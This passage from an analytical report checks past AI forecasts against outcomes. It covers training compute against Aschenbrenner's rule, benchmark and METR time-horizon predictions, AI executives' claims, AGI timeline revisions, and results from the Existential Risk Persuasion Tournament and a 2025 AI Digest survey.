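| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |
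| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 |

On these figures, only xAI exceeded the rule's projection, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models fell 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude short of it. The rule forecast the largest run well until about December 2025, when its projection passed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeded Grok 4's compute. It was a poor forecast of the compute used by the best models. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The rule implies an eighteenfold increase over that period.

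The GPT-4.5 row is doubtful. Epoch AI inferred the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. To estimate OpenAI's spending separately, it instead used the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) and the length of the run (90 to 165 days), because it had better evidence about those. Those ranges give 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. At the rate implied by the Grok 4 estimates, about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, GPT-4.5 would have taken 1.7–8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if OpenAI got only half as much computation from each chip as xAI did, the total would exceed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second method puts GPT-4.5 between just under the rule and four times it, so OpenAI may not have been behind in February 2025.

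### OpenAI spent more and trained a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI had trained each numbered generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times more compute than the last. A GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP or more, but Epoch AI thinks the GPT-5 released in August 2025 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

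Part of the explanation is a change in how developers train models. They first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it on narrower data to make it useful. Until recently they used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024 researchers developed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and found that extra post-training now improved performance at least as much as extra pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

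OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, and Anthropic was already ahead of it in coding. OpenAI also lacked chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more, which would have occupied about half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed them to serve customers and test new training methods. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 had gone to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

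At first, the cost of the record training run grew faster than spending on data centres. Poleg estimates that it has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, while the big cloud companies' capex slightly less than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Then the known record stopped rising, while capex kept growing. AI companies' own compute bills rose too. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The spending in that quarter would cover about twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's.

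Epoch AI expects single runs to grow again because post-training is using more and more compute. In September 2025 it judged that labs could sustain the current growth in post-training compute for little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. Josh You expects no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

### Developers no longer publish the number

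OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody can tell whether Epoch AI's prediction was right unless the company publishes the model's training compute or outsiders find a way to estimate it. The same problem affects almost every recent forecast of training compute. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without disclosing its number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), architecture, training data or training methods. Anthropic told the newsletter Interconnects only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

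Epoch AI has listed 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only one of the totals, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gives no compute estimate for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With compute growing by half an order of magnitude a year, that is an error of about eight months, as large as many of the forecast errors in this field. The method also makes comparing forecasts of compute with forecasts of capability circular, because a model that scores unexpectedly well will seem to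 have used more compute, even if its developer had simply found a better way to train it.

Forecasters who wrote careful questions had this problem too. A prediction market, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, was to resolve to OpenAI's figure or, if OpenAI gave none, to the first credible estimate in a public database. One commenter extended the trend from Grok 3 and estimated about 10²⁷ FLOP. The best evidence since then suggests that training GPT-5 took less compute than training GPT-4.5, but estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by more than a factor of ten.

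In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80. It based the projection on models whose training compute it could estimate. If developers disclose less, the observed count will be lower even if they train as many large models as predicted.

Estimates of training compute for models from late 2025 onwards are only guesses. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were probably the first models to be much larger than GPT-4 and also use the latest methods, with about 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which ranges from half to slightly above the level that Aschenbrenner's rule gives for November 2025.

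The closest thing to an estimate of training compute for a 2026 model is inferred from the model's size. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. At 120 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters active at once. Large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so such a model would have perhaps 5 to 10 trillion in total. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, is plausibly one of the first models that large. But its size is a guess, and even if it is that large, it may have been trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

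## Did forecasts of what AI systems could do come true?

Capability forecasts missed in both directions. Forecasters mostly predicted test scores that were too low, and AI systems sometimes reached a given score years earlier than forecast. When heads of AI companies predicted when AI would outperform people or take over their work, their dates were mostly too early.

### Forecast 12.7%, result 50.3%

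In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast how fast AI would improve. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four tests as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems that are not multiple-choice. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams at levels from high school to postgraduate. The other two tests measured how well models could classify short videos and recognise images altered to fool them.

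The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They had given almost no probability to either result. Video scores were somewhat above the forecast, and scores on the altered images were somewhat below it.

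On the MATH benchmark, the share of right answers was 4.0 times the forecast and the share of wrong answers was 0.57 times. The forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% around June 2025, about three years later than they did.

The 2022 result was partly luck. Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on technical writing, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The later forecasts would still have been badly wrong.

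Hypermind's limit on how wide a range forecasters could enter may have caused some of the error. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but was 90% sure that it would not have done so for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record that worked without any such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

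One reader argued that the forecasters should have allowed for a jump in scores, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH and scores on new tests often rise quickly. The record on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasts were so high, and he suspected the median AI researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. He couldn't check, because nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions.

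### The next round was much closer

In July 2022, after an hour's work with his research group, Steinhardt published *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which gave his forecasts for the following June. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken them to 85%. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a big early gain, so he assumed 60% of that rate and got 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers could easily make, such as training on more mathematical text, and got a similar figure. He settled on 73% after seeing that the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus was 74%.

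| Test | Forecaster | Forecast in July 2022, % | Result in June 2023, % | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hypermind | 64.1 | 69.6 | 1.09 |
| MATH | Steinhardt | 73 | 69.6 | 0.95 |
| MATH | Metaculus | 74 | 69.6 | 0.94 |
| MMLU | Hypermind | 72.5 | 86.4 | 1.19 |
| MMLU | Steinhardt | 82 | 86.4 | 1.05 |

Metaculus's MMLU forecast was also slightly higher than Steinhardt's, and so slightly closer to the result. Its MATH forecast became less accurate over time. The median for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* rose to 76.3%, with half the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result fell just below that range.

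Whether the MATH forecasts were too high depended on the contest's rules. The 69.6% result came from a paper on fine-tuning GPT-4 (training it further on a narrower task). A better method in the same paper added about ten points, but its training data broke the rules. If Steinhardt had allowed it, the result would have been near 80% and the Metaculus forecast would have been too low.

Steinhardt also checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he expected. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he guessed that GPT-4's larger size had added about five points on MATH, a better balance between size and training data four, and more data two. The biggest gain, about eight points, probably came from training the model to write out its solutions step by step. He had anticipated most of these improvements but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He had also not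 considered that a new model could be worse in some respects, and GPT-4 had much less specialised maths training than Minerva.

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then its superforecasters (generalists with strong track records), and Hypermind last. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he could only compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The organisers later found that the experts and superforecasters had both underestimated these scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

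The experts did better than Steinhardt had expected a year earlier. He attributed this partly to effort. His low opinion of researchers' forecasts came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked for numbers and paid a little for accuracy. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

### A forecast for 2030 that came true almost at once

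Four years after the first contest, a panel again underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score an AI system would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

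The error looks smaller when counted in problems instead of percentages. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some model could solve. The panel was still wrong, but on a test this small, solving three more problems can move the score from the 2026 forecast to the 2030 forecast.

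The institute asked about time horizons in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. At that point, the longest horizon of any model at 80% success was about 1.5 hours, according to METR, the research organisation that publishes these measurements. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. This was already above the public's forecast and 91% of the experts' figure, with more than seven months of the year left.

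The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. For the longer term, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies at least 18 months per doubling. They seem to have extended the trend for eight months and then assumed that it would slow sharply.

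### METR's trend was more than a year behind

In March 2025, METR published estimates of the 50% time horizons of models going back to 2019, which had doubled about every seven months. It said that if this continued, AI systems would be able to complete month-long projects on their own by the end of the decade. Like OpenAI with its 2018 compute trend, METR did not promise that the trend would continue.

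The trend can still be run forward as a forecast. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for a later date is

horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days ÷ 207).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days after the trend's starting point. Extrapolating the trend gives a time horizon of 3 hours 11 minutes, but METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.8 times as long. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so the model reached that level about thirteen months early. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast a faster doubling time of about 170 days, but that would still have given only about four hours from the same starting point.

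METR switched to a new set of tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The trend and the outcome therefore come from slightly different measurements. The gap is probably too large for these changes to explain, and it would have been wider without the March correction.

The horizon actually doubled about every 97 days between the two models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series. Fitting only the most recent models would have given a much closer forecast, but in early 2025 there were few of them, and their faster progress could have been noise. Epoch AI also had to choose between a recent and a longer trend for training compute, and there the longer trend worked better.

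Some forecasters underestimated AI progress even though they knew it had accelerated. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of training costs were too high, predicted the 2026 time horizon in mid-January 2026. By early March her forecast seemed clearly too conservative, she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought she had been wrong about that too, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

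### What company leaders said would happen

Executives at AI companies made the best-known forecasts that were too high. Most of the statements in the table come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated predictions with grades for those that have come due.

| Speaker | Statement | Due | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | end of 2025 | missed |
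| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | end of 2025 | mostly missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | missed; nearly true later inside Anthropic, by its own count |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | in 12 to 18 months, "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | late 2026 | depends on Meta's own count |
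| Elon Musk, 2025, on digital superintelligence | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | end of 2026 | not reached |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI that acts "over infinitely long time horizons" | end of 2026 | not reached |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | end of 2026 | met |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | open |

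Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Musk set a higher bar for superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything. In 2024 he expected AGI in 2025. In 2025 he forecast superintelligence no later than 2026, so his new forecast was more ambitious but its date was a year later. Taylor grades the 2024 statement "mostly false" because AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

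Amodei's forecast is the main example of a forecast whose result depends on the company's own measure. He was talking about code in general. Taylor grades the claim false in any sense that matters, because line counts are a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Even by that measure, Anthropic, which has an unusually strong interest in using its own product, had only come close to Amodei's figure about fourteen months after he spoke.

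Altman's statement was more cautious than its reputation suggests, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still counts it as a miss. By September 2026 the site, which names no author, had settled five of the eleven predictions it tracked. One of the five had come true, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The poor score is unsurprising because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. Taylor warns of a similar bias, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon.

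OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" was much more modest and came true easily. Cotra describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems by the summer of 2026. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". By METR's measure at 50% success, that happened in February 2026, several months early. At 80% success, the best model METR had measured by May managed about three hours. Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate, so either one is a fair test of his forecast.

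Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, rates company leaders' forecasts more favorably than their critics do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits that rule if Anthropic's own code is the measure, but Musk's does not. Todd also underestimated progress in his own forecasts from March 2025.

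### Dates for human-level AI moved both ways

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be checked until it arrives or the predicted date passes, but revisions to them can give earlier signs of error. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a predicted date later as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the early forecasts were biased, and large swings in both directions suggest that forecasters are reacting too strongly to recent news.

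| Forecaster | Event | Earlier date | Later date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | 13 years earlier |
| Surveyed AI researchers | full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) | 48 years earlier |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | about 2030 (in 2025) | October 2032 (in July 2026) | about 2 years later |
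| *AI 2027* and then Lifland | AI that can replace a company's programmers | about 2028 (in April 2025) | May 2031 (in late 2025) | about 3 years later |
| Lifland | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | March 2032 (in late 2025) | 2027 (in November 2026) | about 5 years earlier |

Thirteen years is a very large change between surveys one year apart (survey dates from Sarma and colleagues), though that year included the release of ChatGPT. The first survey, in 2016, put full automation about 120 years away, around 2136. The median then moved almost three decades later by 2022 and almost five decades earlier in the following year, which makes it a poor guide to when full automation will happen.

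Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' date is three years later than in the 2023 survey, even though AI had improved in between, but the two surveys defined AGI differently. The 2026 definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

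Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025. These figures are rounded and come from questions with different criteria, and the report was mostly drafted by language models and checked by people. By July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, and the median for a weaker system was August 2028. The median for general AI had therefore probably moved a couple of years later, even as models were exceeding METR's trend.

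The *AI 2027* team revised its forecasts most often. It originally forecast a superhuman coder in about 2028. By the end of 2025, Lifland's model, with every input at his median, gave May 2031 for a similar milestone. The team had based its model on time horizons, but in August 2026 its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate programming. The update added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

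In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The forecast moved by more than a year because of a single METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and the team published quickly and warned of possible errors.

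### Tests and practical usefulness

Many people say that forecasters underestimate AI on tests and overestimate its usefulness. The MATH contest and the predictions about agents fit that description, as does a tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute, the number of research papers and, slightly, economic indicators. Across all the questions together, the errors cancelled out and there was no sign of overall bias.

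The tournament is weak evidence about usefulness. Its economic questions covered things like the stock-market value of technology companies, which can change for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. The overestimate on those questions was also small enough to be chance. Most of the answers came in before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after them, when few businesses had anything useful to buy. The forecasters did poorly overall, averaging a score of 0.70 compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's numerical questions.

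Some forecasts of narrow, checkable achievements were also too high. Taylor graded a prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025, but none did.

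Who made a forecast and how they made it explain the direction of its error at least as well as its subject does. Panels that had to give a probability for every outcome tended to assume progress would slow, while people who volunteered bold claims in interviews or on social media tended to expect too much. Executives rarely predicted test scores, and the panels seldom had to say when AI would do particular jobs. Comparing the executives' record on usefulness with the panels' record on tests therefore can't separate the effect of who made the forecast from the effect of what it was about.

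In December 2024, Cotra answered eleven questions about 2025 in the survey that Epoch AI later analysed. Five were about benchmarks and one was about AI companies' revenue, a rough measure of usefulness. Planned Obsolescence reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about the revenue, the opposite of the usual pattern and of the errors she thought she had made in earlier years.

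## Does the difference remain when the same people forecast both?

The best way to separate who made a forecast from what it was about is to compare the same people's forecasts of inputs and capabilities. Three sources came close to allowing this and now have results: a 2022 forecasting tournament, a survey about 2025, and *AI 2027*. Only *AI 2027* was clearly more accurate on inputs than on capabilities. The tournament participants were badly wrong about both. The survey didn't ask about spending or compute, but its respondents predicted test scores better than revenue.

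### The 2022 tournament missed on money and on test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to 31 October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers over four stages. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to encourage accurate forecasts and reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

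Participants forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $50 million, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was below the cost of a model that already existed but that OpenAI had not yet announced. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated the record cost at $60 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* noted that year that the superforecasters' figure was already wrong.

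The tournament had 172 questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary of those results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, gives no outcome for the spending question, so outside estimates are needed. At about $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, imply a cost of $170 million to $790 million. Even the bottom of this range is five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was closer, at about twice the highest known cost.

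The superforecasters also expected computing to be more expensive than it was. Their median for the end of 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate was already outside their 90% range. Part of the gap arises because the question was about retail prices at launch, and big companies pay two to three times less. But some participants also used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Multiplying the superforecasters' two medians gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, which is roughly GPT-4's training compute and half of what Google had used for Gemini Ultra a year before the deadline.

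### Why the spending forecasts were so low

Participants who gave low figures mostly multiplied the cost of recent models by a modest factor, while those who gave high figures followed Cotra in estimating how much companies could afford. The low forecasters had some evidence for their view. One team pointed out that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, with DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's language model PaLM costing about the same.

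Another team compared recent models with a much steeper trend, on which the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, so the team concluded that costs had flattened. The steep trend had broken, but at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues later found, GPT-3's cost would have reached about $240 million by the end of 2024, inside the range for GPT-4.5. Nobody in 2022 could have been sure of that rate, but the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply growth of only 6–11% a year.

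The other main argument was that a shortage of training text would keep models small for a while. One team inferred this from DeepMind's 2022 results with a model called Chinchilla, which suggested that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team wrote that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". OpenAI in fact trained GPT-4 with about seventy times the compute of GPT-3.

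Participants also noted, correctly, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and the big cloud companies' capex did fall slightly in 2023. The cost of the largest run rose anyway, because a $50 million or $100 million experiment was a tiny part of those budgets. Some forecasters suspected that the recent spending had been researchers showing off and that companies would soon cut back. The experts started with higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, so the discussion made their forecasts less accurate.

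### The same participants on AI results

The institute reports how much probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on MATH and MMLU, the maths and general-knowledge tests from Steinhardt's contest, and on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

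| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Grok 4 has already cost more than the median participant's 95th percentile for the most expensive run by 2030. Since that record can't fall, the typical participant gave less than a 5% chance to something that has already happened. The superforecasters gave the AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. By this rough measure, both groups did worse on spending than on capabilities. The comparison uses four AI questions and only one spending question, which looked eight years ahead. It therefore can't show that spending was harder to forecast, though it does show that spending wasn't easy for these people to forecast.

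The forecasters were also the same people only in a loose sense. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each compute question, and five or six of those experts specialised in AI. Hadshar therefore pooled all the experts for the $60 million figure, while the institute's probabilities for AI results come from AI experts.

Participants expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

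Superforecasters may have less of an advantage in AI than elsewhere. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, with little evidence that it carries over to technical subjects. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the simple rules.

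### Low spending forecasts did not account for all the scepticism

Hadshar also checked how much of the participants' doubt about advanced AI came from their forecasts of inputs. Cotra's model uses forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The tournament defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance that developers could afford it by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070.

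A similar model from Epoch AI, the Direct Approach, gives 53% for the same date with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the experts said 16%. So both groups were much more doubtful about what compute would achieve than about how much of it there would be, even though their compute forecasts were already too low. They might object to the assumptions in both models, and Hadshar thinks they probably would. Nobody can check these forecasts for decades, but the gap suggests that many participants didn't think of capabilities as following from compute.

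The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose views about long-term dangers deserved more trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the questions about 2024 and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI, so the result is only weak evidence about whether accuracy on AI questions in particular is related to views about the risks of AI.

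### The 2025 survey was better on test scores than on revenue

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress during 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. The respondents expected much faster AI progress than the tournament's superforecasters did. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of such machines leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

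The survey covered five benchmarks that test research engineering, programming, hacking, computer use and advanced mathematics. Respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Some also gave an 80% range, which should contain the outcome about 80% of the time if people judge their own uncertainty well.

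| Quantity | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Ratio error | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 | 86% |
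| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 77% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3 | 73% |

The 40% forecast on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined answers that were too low with answers that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of about 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%. The median answer given before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median given afterwards was about 10% above it. The early respondents could not have known that the record was about to rise so much, and the later ones slightly overreacted. OpenAI's figure was also a little too high a starting point for the later respondents, because Epoch AI's own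 tests, which determined the outcome, never gave o3 more than 18.7%.

The o3 announcement also lifted the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Respondents then overestimated how much further it would rise, partly because scores on other tests had climbed quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve. They underestimated the rise on Cybench. Some thought the test would be very hard but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose.

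Two of the benchmark results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare.

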